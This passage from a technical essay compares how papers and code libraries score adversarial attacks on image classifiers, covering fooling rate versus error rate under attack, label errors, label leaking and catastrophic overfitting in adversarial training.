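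Even the 13% isn't a conditional success rate for the target model, because the filter requires only the source model to have classified the clean images correctly. The target may have misclassified some of them, even if the two models are equally accurate overall. Suppose 100 images pass the filter, and the target misclassifies 5 of them when clean and 13 after the attack, including the same 5. The transfer rate is 13%, but the attack caused errors on 8 of the 95 images that the target first got right, so the conditional success rate is 8.4%. The real figure can't be calculated from the published tables because they don't include the target's clean predictions for the filtered images.

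Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, avoid this problem when they measure transfer. They count a success only when the target model f' predicts a different class for the attacked image than for the clean one, f'(x') ≠ f'(x). If the target makes the same mistake on both images, that mistake doesn't count as a success.

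### How the 2017 contest chose and scored its images

The organisers of the 2017 contest between attackers and defenders dealt with initial classification mistakes before anyone ran an attack. They wanted photographs that no competitor could have trained on, so they collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset. Kurakin and colleagues report that the organisers labelled these images with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. The organisers gave competitors 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final.

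This procedure selects images that the labelling model classified correctly, so that model's clean predictions always match the true labels, and all three success rates would be equal for it. The defending models were different and could still misclassify some of the clean images, but probably not many, because a photograph that one good classifier classifies correctly is usually easy for another.

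The scores suggest that this worked for at least one defence. The organisers entered a plain fast gradient sign attack as a baseline, and the defence that resisted it best had an error rate of only 1.7% against it. A defence that misclassified a fifth of the clean images could have reached that figure only if the attack had corrected nearly all of those mistakes.

Each non-targeted attack received one point whenever a defence gave an attacked image any label other than the true one. With D as the set of defences and a(x) as the image that attack a produces from x, the score was

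Score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) Σ_d Σ_x 1{d(a(x)) ≠ y}

The score is the error rate under attack, averaged over the defences. The winning attack, from a team at Tsinghua University, earned 410,363 points and scored 78.2%. That implies a maximum of 525,000 points, or 5,000 images times 105 defences.

The organisers also needed rules for programs that crashed or ran out of time, since a missing answer is neither right nor wrong. Each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images. An attack got no points for an image it failed to produce in time. If a defence failed on any image, the organisers left that defence out when scoring the attacks, so that nobody could win by making a defence crash.

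An average over 105 defences can hide large differences between them. The winning attack caused an error rate of only 13.6% against the defence where it did worst. The runner-up had a slightly lower average, 77.7%, but its worst result was 34.1%. The runner-up might have been the safer choice for someone attacking a single unknown system.

### One name for several quantities

In their results section, Kurakin and colleagues call the contest score a "fooling rate", although it compares predictions with true labels. Weng and colleagues use the same name for the share of all images whose prediction changes. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates attacks on classifiers of radar images, in which the attacker places metal reflectors on and around a vehicle. Its fooling rate is the conditional success rate. The paper presents "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate"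 as names for the same measure, and credits "fooling rate" to *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which defined success as a changed prediction.

The term "attack success rate" is no more reliable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use it for the conditional rate. In *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) study traffic signs with black and white stickers on them. They define the untargeted attack success rate as the probability that the classifier gives an attacked sign any class other than its true one, which is the error rate under attack. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes attack success rate as the percentage of attacks that cause a model to misclassify. This could mean either rate, depending on whether an attack can be said to cause a mistake on an image the model already got wrong.

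Definitions can differ even within one paper. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) first describes an adversarial example as an image x' with f(x') ≠ f(x) = y, which requires the model to have classified the clean image x correctly. Its formula for the success rate omits that requirement and counts every input whose prediction after the attack differs from y.

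| Source | Name of the measure | Quantity | Result for the 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | fooling rate | fooling rate | 68% |
| Lemeire and colleagues | fooling rate | conditional success rate | 75% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2017 contest | score, or fooling rate | error rate under attack | 77% |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | attack success rate | conditional success rate | 75% |
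| Zhao and Stamm | untargeted attack success rate | error rate under attack | 77% |
| Qin and colleagues | success rate | error rate under attack | 77% |

The three rates can differ from one another by at most the model's clean error rate, so confusing them can matter more when clean accuracy is low. Lemeire and colleagues' main classifier had a test accuracy of 99.6%, so on those test images the three rates would be within 0.4 points of one another. The models that Qin and colleagues tested on handwritten digits had clean errors of 0.6% or 0.7%, so the missing requirement made almost no difference there. On ImageNet, with a clean error of 22%, it could make a large difference.

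Lemeire and colleagues' headline figure, an average fooling rate of 69.1% with four reflectors, is the mean of the rates for each class of vehicle, so each class has equal weight however many images it contains. Suppose one class has 900 images and a success rate of 80%, and another has 100 images and a success rate of 20%. The average of the two classes is 50%, but the attack succeeds on 74% of the images. Both figures are valid, but a rate averaged over classes can't be compared directly with one calculated over all images.

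### What the code libraries count

Many researchers call a software library's function instead of writing these formulas themselves, so they adopt the library's definition. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library that IBM released, the function compute_success uses prediction change for non-targeted attacks. It runs the model on the clean and attacked images and returns the share of predictions that differ, which is 68% in the 1,000-image example.

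In MindArmour, a library from Huawei (2019), the function mis_classification_rate divides the number of attacked predictions that differ from the true label by the number of inputs, giving 77%. According to a comment in the code, a higher value means a more successful attack, but an attack that did nothing would score 20%. The attack success rate in SecML-Torch is also an error rate, computed as one minus the accuracy on attacked images. A second version, for combining several attacks, counts an image as a success if any of them produces a wrong answer. An image that was misclassified before the attacks therefore counts as a success unless every attack corrects the prediction.

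According to the *FAQ* for Foolbox 2.3, an older release, the program doesn't attack an image that the model already misclassifies. It returns the clean image as a successful adversarial example at distance zero. If the user supplies true labels, the 200 initial mistakes in the example would count as successes alongside the 600 images that the attack breaks, for a success rate of 80%. None of the initial mistakes would become correct predictions, because Foolbox leaves those images unchanged.

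The zeros also lower the average perturbation size. If each of the 600 broken images needed a change of size 4, the average over all 800 successes would be 3. The effect is greatest for the least accurate models. A user can avoid this by removing the initially misclassified images before running the attack.

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for an extension of ART, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Robust" accuracy covers all attacked images, and "adversarial" accuracy covers only those the model classified correctly before the attack. In the example they are 23% and 25%. The documentation suggests subtracting either one from clean accuracy to see how well the model withstands the attack. This works only for robust accuracy, which is a share of the same 1,000 images as clean accuracy, whereas adversarial accuracy is a share of only 800. An attack that did nothing would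 leave adversarial accuracy at 100%, and subtracting that from a clean accuracy of 80% gives −20 points.

Holistic AI's *Metrics* likewise defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of initially correct images that stay correct, or one minus the conditional success rate. But the code makes the true labels optional. If the user omits them, the function returns the share of all predictions that stay the same, which is one minus the fooling rate. In the 1,000-image example, omitting the labels raises the result from 25% to 32% for the same model and attack.

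The code includes a four-image example that shows the difference on a scale small enough to check by eye.

| Image | True label | Clean prediction | Attacked prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0 | the attack broke it |
| 2nd | 0 | 0 | 0 | stayed right |
| 3rd | 1 | 0 | 1 | the attack repaired it |
| 4th | 1 | 1 | 1 | stayed right |

With the true labels, the function ignores the third image and returns 2/3, because two of the three initially correct predictions stayed correct. Without them, it counts the third image as a failure, even though the attack corrected its prediction, and returns 2/4. The ordinary accuracy on the attacked images is 3/4, the same as before the attack, because the attack corrected one prediction and made another wrong.

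## Reasons for and against using the clean prediction

Researchers who compare the attacked prediction with the clean prediction f(x) and those who compare it with the true label y disagree mainly about images that the model got wrong before the attack, such as the 200 in the 1,000-image example. They disagree partly about whether a mistake that was already there should count as a success for the attacker, and partly for practical reasons, because true labels are sometimes missing or wrong.

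### An attack that changes nothing

A success measure should be zero for an attack that leaves every image unchanged. The fooling rate is zero in this case, but the error rate under attack includes all the mistakes the model already makes on clean images. For the linear ImageNet classifier with 3% accuracy, the error rate would be 97% even if the attacker did nothing.

The problem also arises with backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger pattern makes the model assign images to a chosen class. The usual success rate is the share of triggered images assigned to that class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) also reports this rate for models trained with clean labels. It was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer but 6.1% for dogs classified as cats, because even an untampered model confuses some dogs with cats. The paper calls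 this rate the "clean-label floor" and warns against comparing pairs of classes without it.

*S⁴ST* (2024) describes a similar check for a targeted attack on Baidu's image-recognition service, in which clean images had a success rate of 0%. This baseline tends to be low for targeted attacks because the classifier assigns few clean images to the chosen class by mistake. When researchers score a non-targeted attack against true labels, every clean image the classifier gets wrong raises the baseline.

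Supporters of true labels can reply that the score should start above zero. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) defines a classifier as robust on an image if it gives the true label for every version the attacker can produce, and assumes that the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. An image that the model already misclassifies therefore counts as a success for the attacker. This makes sense for someone defending a system, because a smuggler whose bag the airport scanner already misreads doesn't need a perturbation.

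The ordinary errors can also be separated out afterwards. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error of a two-class model under the best possible attack into two parts:

Robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that the attacker can push across the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes.

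Subtracting the clean error rate is less exact for a real attack. In the 1,000-image example, 77% − 20% = 57%, although the attack broke 60% of the images. The three-point difference comes from the 30 images it repaired, which the model had misclassified before the attack. The best possible attacker would have left the initial mistakes alone, giving an error rate of 20% + 60% = 80%.

Random noise can also change predictions, so the fooling rate doesn't measure only the attacker's skill, even though it is zero for an unchanged image. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 ImageNet images that seven networks all classified correctly. They added random noise or changed the contrast, moving no pixel value by more than 38 on the 0-to-255 scale. This changed at least one network's prediction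 on 9,615 of the images, about half. The allowed changes were large and the rate for any single network must be lower, but the result is a good reason to report the fooling rate for random noise of the same size next to the attack's.

### Scoring without labels

Because the fooling rate compares a model's answers only with each other, any folder of unlabelled photographs will do.

The same idea is useful in training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) uses the fact that the loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus a "smoothness" term, which measures how far the model's output on x' can move from its output on x. Only the ordinary loss needs labels, so developers can reduce the smoothness term using unlabelled images.

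There is a similar rule for counting successes. An image that was right before the attack and whose prediction didn't change is still right afterwards, so

Accuracy under attack ≥ clean accuracy − fooling rate

A researcher could estimate clean accuracy from a small labelled sample and the fooling rate from a large unlabelled one, provided both samples came from the same source. Together, these two figures set bounds on accuracy under attack, but the bounds may be wide. With a clean accuracy of 80% and a fooling rate of 68%, accuracy under attack is at least 12%, but it could be as high as 52% if the attack corrected all 200 initial mistakes. In the example, it was 23%.

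Labels are a particular problem with commercial services, whose classes differ from those of any public dataset. *StyLess* (2023) tested 1,000 attacked ImageNet images on Google Cloud Vision, which doesn't cover all of ImageNet's classes, so it counted a success whenever the service's top label changed. Its method succeeded on 85.2% of the images, compared with 75.6% for an earlier method. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used the same measure on the same service and reports a 91% fooling rate. However, its 100 test images were ones that the service had first classified correctly, so someone still had to check the service's labels for the clean images.

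*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) scored four commercial services against true labels, which takes more work than using clean predictions. The test used 200 images from ten ImageNet classes. For each class and service, the researchers went through the labels returned for the clean images and picked out by hand those that counted as correct. "Gun" might be acceptable for "weapon", for example. The services also return several labels with confidence scores, so the researchers discarded any label below a threshold, which was 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. Averaged over all attack settings, the services misclassified between 6% and 23% of the attacked images. The researchers advise against ranking the services by these figures, because the results depend on the classes and the hand-made lists. The results also depend on the threshold. With a 50% threshold, an image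 counts as misclassified if an attack lowers the confidence of its correct label from 51% to 49%, even if that label still ranks first.

Comparing top labels avoids this work, but a new label isn't always a mistake. If a service's top label changes from "sport" to "baseball", both labels may be right. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), a preprint on an attack against Google's service, doesn't count a change from "tabby cat" to "persian cat" as a success, even though the second label is wrong. High fooling rates on commercial services may therefore include many harmless changes.

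In multi-label classification, the model gives a separate yes-or-no answer for every class, and few images get all correct answers. If there were 80 classes and each answer were independently 99% accurate, only 45% of images would be entirely correct. Leaving out every image with an initial mistake would discard most of the test set. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel instead counts "flips", which are answers that differ from the model's answers on the clean images.

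One of van Thiel's examples is a photograph of a person and a fire hydrant, in which the model also detected a car and an umbrella that weren't there. An attack called ML-DeepFool flipped eight labels, removing all four of these and adding four others. Removing the car and the umbrella corrected two errors. Compared with what the photograph shows, the model's wrong answers therefore rose by four, from two to six.

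### Wrong labels in the test set

Even when labels exist, some are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find test images with doubtful labels, then showed each image to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Test set | Images | Wrong labels found | Share |
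|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

Nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag, so the true numbers are probably higher. Volkov and colleagues rechecked all of ImageNet and put the figure at about 12%.

Wrong labels can distort an attack's measured success. One photograph of a sidewinder, for example, is labelled "Saharan horned viper" in the dataset. If a model correctly answers "sidewinder" and the attack leaves that answer unchanged, scoring against the label still counts a success for the attacker. If the attack changes the answer to "Saharan horned viper", it has broken a correct prediction, but this is scored as correcting an error. Measuring whether the prediction changed gives the sensible result in both cases.

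Such cases are common among the best models. The figures from Volkov and colleagues imply that EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, correctly classified about 1,400 images whose original label was wrong. Excluding images with no valid class, that is roughly a third of the predictions that would count as mistakes under the original labels.

Some of these effects cancel out in the totals. EVA-02 also repeats many of the dataset's errors, and its accuracy hardly changes with the new labels, from 91.33% to 91.38%. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels didn't change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Both results are for clean images, and the effects might not cancel out under attack. Still, wrong labels can't shift the error rate under attack by more than the fraction of test labels that are wrong. On CIFAR-10 that is probably about half a point, which is negligible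 when an attack causes errors on most images. On ImageNet it could be several points, enough to affect a close comparison.

Measuring success against the clean prediction doesn't help when an image has several correct labels. One validation image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk and a computer keyboard. An attack that changes the prediction from "computer mouse" to "desk" counts as a success against both the clean prediction and the true label, although "desk" is also correct.

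### A model that always gives the same answer

The best-known objection to prediction change is that a useless model can get a perfect score. A classifier that labels every image "teapot" has a fooling rate of zero under any attack. For this reason, Mahloujifar and colleagues had to exclude constant classifiers from their theorem on prediction-change risk. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) uses "stability" for a prediction that no permitted change can alter, and "robustness" only for one that is also correct.

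Nobody would deploy the teapot program, but milder versions of it are harder to spot. A developer could make a model predict the most common class whenever its confidence was low, which would probably reduce both its fooling rate and its accuracy.

The obvious remedy is to report clean accuracy next to the fooling rate, which exposes the teapot program. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) recommends stability for security certification, because no manipulation of an input can change a stable prediction. However, a stable prediction can still be wrong. If a malware detector already classifies a malicious file as harmless, the attacker doesn't need to disguise it.

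Scoring against true labels doesn't always expose a constant classifier either. If 90% of the scans in a medical test set are healthy, one that always predicts "healthy" has an error rate of only 10% under every attack. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which a constant classifier beats a perfect one. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into narrow strips that alternate between two classes. Each strip is as wide as the attacker's budget, so the attacker can move any point into a strip of the other class.

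| | Perfect classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean inputs | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary error | 100% | 0% |
| Error under attack | 100% | 50% |

As with the two spheres, the attack changes the true class of the inputs, and the perfect classifier still labels them all correctly. If the perturbations were too small to change what an image shows, a perfect classifier would make no errors under attack, and the constant classifier would still be wrong half the time.

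### Repaired images and moves between wrong classes

The fooling rate counts a repaired image as a success for the attacker, even though the user now gets the right answer. Very small changes can repair an image. *Amicable Aid* (2021) describes a photograph of an otterhound that a standard network, VGG16, mistook for another breed, the Dandie Dinmont. A faint perturbation made the network classify it correctly with the highest possible confidence. The researchers had designed that perturbation to help, but repairs don't always require the true label. *Self corrective Perturbations for Semantic Segmentation and Classification* (2017) reports that perturbations computed from a network's own predictions could correct its mistakes.

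How much it matters that an attack can correct a wrong prediction depends on the number of classes. With two classes, changing a wrong prediction always corrects it. With a thousand, the prediction could instead change to any of 998 other wrong classes, although the correct class is often a close competitor. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes confident mistakes that small perturbations turned into correct predictions, and suggests that the original images already contained good evidence for the correct class. In the 1,000-image example, 30 of the 680 changed predictions, or about 4%, are corrections.

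One reply is that a model that gives the right answer only after someone adds faint noise is still unstable, and a stability measure should record that. Another is that repairs can be malicious. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) introduces "hypocritical examples", misclassified images that a "false friend" alters so that the model gets them right. Anyone who tested a poor model on such images would overestimate it. But an ordinary non-targeted attacker isn't trying to do this, and counting accidental repairs as damage to the user is hard to defend.

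A move from one wrong class to another is less clear-cut. If a model has already mistaken a sidewinder for a horned viper and an attack changes the answer to "rock python", scoring against true labels counts both mistakes equally. The change could still matter a great deal to someone with a snakebite, because the first two snakes are venomous and a python isn't. Scoring by prediction change does count the move, but it would also count the reverse move, which might make the user safer. Neither standard accounts for how serious a mistake is.

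Most users care whether the answer is right. Wang and colleagues chose true labels for their overall measure to assess how well the network performs across the data, and benchmarks of robust accuracy also use true labels. But some users mainly need consistency. A website might use a classifier's answers to recognise repeat uploads of a banned picture. If the classifier wrongly calls the picture a teapot every time, the website can still recognise it, but an attack that changes the answer to the correct one would make the website miss it.

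### Scoring only the images the model first got right

Researchers can avoid most of these arguments by leaving out images that the model misclassifies before the attack. On the remaining images, the clean prediction is the true label, so the two standards agree. An attack has no initial mistakes to correct, and one that does nothing scores zero. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks that work without access to the model's internals, describes this as the usual practice in evaluating them.

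The drawback is that a weaker model may face an easier test, because it has already misclassified many of the fragile images. Ozbulak and colleagues found evidence for a link between difficulty and fragility even among images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. The closer a network's top two class probabilities were for an image, the more often attacks on that image transferred between networks (a correlation of 0.58 for projected gradient descent). The same attacks also had very different success rates on images that ordinary noise could disturb and images that it couldn't.

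This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test set has 500 sturdy images and 500 fragile ones. Model A is accurate, while model B misclassifies most of the fragile images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy images right before the attack | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, the attack breaks | 250 (50%) | 275 (55%) |
| Fragile images right before the attack | 400 | 100 |
| Of these, the attack breaks | 340 (85%) | 90 (90%) |
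| Conditional success rate | 590/900 = 65.6% | 365/600 = 60.8% |
| Still right after the attack | 310 | 235 |

The attack breaks a larger share of model B's correct answers on both kinds of image, and B has fewer correct answers left after the attack. Yet the attack's overall conditional success rate is lower on B, so B looks more robust. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs because fragile images make up 44% of model A's test but only 17% of model B's.

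Testing both models on images that both classified correctly before the attack restores the order. If model A also got all of B's 600 images right, and the attack breaks the same proportions as before, A's rate on those images is 335/600 = 55.8%, against 60.8% for B. But the shared set shrinks as the comparison includes more models. Ozbulak and colleagues used 19,025 images, 38% of the ImageNet validation set, because all seven networks had to classify each image correctly, including the much older and weaker AlexNet. Adding or removing a weak model can therefore change every other model's score.

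Sampling also adds some uncertainty. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of the shared images at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the transfer rate between a given pair of networks could differ by up to 12.5 points between draws. For a rate near 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about that size between the most extreme draws, while two typical draws would differ by about two points. A sample of 1,000 images can detect large differences between models, but not small ones.

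The fooling rate covers all 1,000 images for both models, so it avoids the unequal test sets. It can still favour the weaker model, depending on how easily the initial mistaken predictions change. If the attack changes 90% of those predictions, the fooling rates are 68% for model A and 72.5% for model B. If it changes only 40%, they are 63% and 52.5%, and B looks more stable because the attack leaves most of its 400 mistaken predictions unchanged.

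### Choosing a measure

The conditional success rate is usually the best choice for comparing the strength of two attacks on one model, because both are tested on the same initially correct images. If there are no labels, the fooling rate is a reasonable substitute. The attacks also need to work under the same constraints. *Back in Black* (2021) cites two attacks on Inception v3 with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%, and warns that rates from different papers are comparable only when the rules for a successful attack match.

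The fooling rate is the natural measure of a model's stability because it measures how often the prediction changes. It should be reported with the clean accuracy, since a model that gives every image the same label is stable but useless. A test with random noise should also be included to show how much of the instability appears only under a deliberate attack.

Harm to users is best measured by how far the attack lowers the model's accuracy against true labels. In the 1,000-image example, accuracy drops by 57 points. Anyone planning a defence should allow for a drop of 60 points, because an attacker who knew which images the model already got wrong could leave those alone.

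## Which label the attack itself is given

A gradient attack uses a label to compute the loss, and a success rate compares the attacked prediction with a label afterwards. A non-targeted attack can increase the loss on the true label, J(x, y), or on the clean prediction, J(x, f(x)). Whichever it uses, its success can be measured against either label.

If the model classified the clean image correctly, y and f(x) are the same, so both losses produce the same attacked image. The losses differ only on images the model misclassified before the attack, such as the 200 in the 1,000-image example.

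Many researchers use the true label both to define success and to build the attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, defines an untargeted attack as one that makes the prediction differ from the true label, and builds it by raising the loss on that label. Cao and Gong found that such attacks changed images more than necessary, so they instead ran a targeted attack towards every class except the true one and kept the smallest change that worked. If the model already misclassifies an image, one of those targets is its current prediction, which takes no change to reach. An experimenter who wants the prediction to change would have to exclude the clean prediction from the targets instead of the true label.

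### What one step does to a wrong prediction

A classifier's logits, z, are its scores before softmax, and p stands for the resulting probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, J = −log p_label, the gradient for the logit of class k is

∂J/∂z_k = p_k − 1{k = label}

Raising the loss therefore lowers the logit of the chosen label and raises all the others, especially that of the most probable of them. If the model is already wrong and the chosen label is the true one, the logit raised most is that of the wrong class the model already predicts, so the prediction often stays the same and the model becomes more confident in it. If the chosen label is instead the clean prediction, the attack lowers the logit of that wrong class and most strongly raises that of its closest competitor, which may be the true class.

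A three-class model shows both effects. The model takes three numbers as its "image" and uses each one directly as the logit of one class. The image's true label is "sidewinder", but the model predicts "horned viper". The attacker takes one gradient sign step with ε = 0.3.

| Class | Clean logit | Clean probability | Gradient, true-label loss | Logit after the step | Gradient, predicted-label loss | Logit after the step |
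|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder | 2.0 | 37% | −0.63 | 1.7 | +0.37 | 2.3 |
| Horned viper | 2.4 | 55% | +0.55 | 2.7 | −0.45 | 2.1 |
| Rock python | 0.5 | 8% | +0.08 | 0.8 | +0.08 | 0.8 |

With the true-label loss, the model still predicts "horned viper", and its probability rises from 55% to 66%. With the predicted-label loss, the attack corrects the model's mistake by moving the true label, "sidewinder", into first place with 49%.

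In this model, the true-label step can never change the wrong prediction, because it adds the same amount to both wrong logits. In a real network, some logits respond more than others. Suppose the rock python logit still starts at 0.5 but is the sum of three inputs instead of one, so that a step raises it by 3ε. The true-label step then leaves "horned viper" in place up to ε = 0.95 and produces "rock python" beyond that. The predicted-label step repairs the image for ε between 0.2 and 0.75 but produces "rock python" above 0.75, so a larger ε can undo a repair.

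With only two classes, the true-label and predicted-label losses push a misclassified image in exactly opposite directions, so the predicted-label step is the same as a step designed to correct the mistake.

An iterative attack that uses the predicted label should take it from the clean image and keep it fixed. If the attack used the current prediction at every step instead, the second step in the table's example would raise the loss on "sidewinder". The logits would return to 2.0 and 2.4, and the prediction to "horned viper".

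### Label leaking

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found a stranger effect of the true-label loss while using attacks to train networks. In this method, called adversarial training, developers attack some of the training images and teach the network to give them their true labels. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet this way, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and drawing a random budget of up to 16 for each one.

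They trained one network with the gradient sign step on true labels and another with a single step towards the least likely class. They then tested each network on the 50,000 validation images with the attack it had trained on.

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
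| One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. At ε = 8 it classified about 6,050 more images correctly, so the attack must have corrected at least that many of its roughly 11,700 initial mistakes, or over half.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. A single-step attack changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label in the loss. During training, the pattern for a label appeared repeatedly on images that had that label, so the network could learn to recognise the pattern instead of the object. In the test, the attacker used the true label again, which added a pattern to the image that identified that label. The least-likely-class attack never uses the true label, so its pattern adds no information about that label beyond what the network already gets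 from the image.

A label counts as leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made using the true label but misclassifies the version made without it. An older MNIST classifier that had also trained on attacked images leaked 79 labels among 10,000 test digits at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaks before.

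"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends against testing networks with one-step attacks that use the true label. The attack can instead use the model's most likely class, or push the model's whole set of output probabilities away from those for the clean image. Label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because several small steps produce more varied patterns that are harder to recognise.

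However, attacks given the predicted label worked badly for training. In a separate comparison, Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on different one-step attacks and tested them against the true-label step at ε = 8.

| Label used in the training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| True label | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| Predicted label | 76.4% | 40.9% |
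| Random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Least likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |

The true-label and predicted-label attacks are identical on every image that the network classifies correctly at that point in training, so the gap between 85.3% and 40.9% must start with the images it misclassifies. A likely reason is that a pattern built on the true label indicates the correct class even when the network's prediction is wrong, while one built on the predicted label indicates only what the network already predicts. Kurakin and colleagues recommended using a random class or the least likely class for attacks during training.

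Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, disagreed and kept the true label, arguing that training needs the strongest attack available. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the true-label step reduced accuracy more than the random-class or least-likely-class step did, both for an ordinary network and for networks trained on each of the three attacks. They also attacked a finished network using copies of it saved early in training. These attacks fooled it much more often than attacks computed on the finished network itself, so one-step training had partly made the network produce weak attacks.

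### Leaking when the training attack has no true labels

Removing true labels from training doesn't always prevent the effect. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 using only the least-likely-class step. It correctly classified 92.3% of clean images and 95.2% of images attacked with the true-label step at ε = 16. So a network can benefit from the true-label pattern without having trained on it. This result is consistent with the advice to test with predicted labels, because the test attack used true ones.

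They attribute this to the shape of the loss. They compared the gradient at a clean image with the gradient a short way along the attack's path. For changes of about 1 to 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, the two were slightly negatively correlated in an adversarially trained network. The loss rises at first and then falls along the original direction, so one long step overshoots the peak. The least-likely-class and true-label steps reach points with similar gradients, so training on one can distort the loss for both. An iterative attack avoids this problem by recomputing the direction as it goes, and it reduced the same network's accuracy to 9.2% at a budget of only 4.

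Similarly, in the 2016 results, changing the label removed the suspicious result but hardly made the network more robust. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained with the least-likely-class step reached about 74% accuracy against that attack at ε = 8, with no sign of label leaking. When they repeated the step several times within the same budget, accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

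### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers now study this problem mainly as part of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network being trained on one-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero accuracy under multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle to low-compute adversarial training.

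*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the multi-step attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | 75.2% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| After the collapse | 75.9% | 99.3% | 0.1% |

One experiment built the attack on each image from a random label, to test whether the one-step pattern carried that label. If it did not, the prediction would match the random label at most 10% of the time. After the collapse, it matched about 40% of the time at a budget of 8 and over 90% at a budget of 16. The prediction depended largely on the label used in the attack's loss, whatever the picture showed. Much of this effect depended on one of the 64 channels in the first layer. Removing that channel cut accuracy under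 the one-step attack from 99.3% to 13.0% and changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, tracked the training images using the same five groups as the 1,000-image example. When the collapse occurred, the attack broke few correct predictions and moved most of the initially misclassified images to their true class. Attacking only the misclassified images during training made it unstable and lowered robust accuracy. Attacking only the correctly classified ones was more stable, but the network ended up less robust than one trained on attacks against every image. The initially misclassified images therefore contribute to the collapse, but leaving them unattacked isn't a complete solution.

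Two later papers also support the idea that the patterns carry labels. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) reports that, after the collapse, a pattern made from one image can push other images towards the intended label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the patterns to backdoor triggers, one for each class. They added a term to the training loss that discourages an image's pattern from resembling the average pattern for its class. At a budget of 16/255, the network finished training with 34.0% accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with 0% without the term.

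Other accounts give labels a smaller role. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the network losing features that several classes share. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a copy of a network every 100 batches and found that the collapse happened between two consecutive copies. Accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust. Moving from that average to the collapsed weights removed about three quarters of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so training did almost nothing to reverse the drift.

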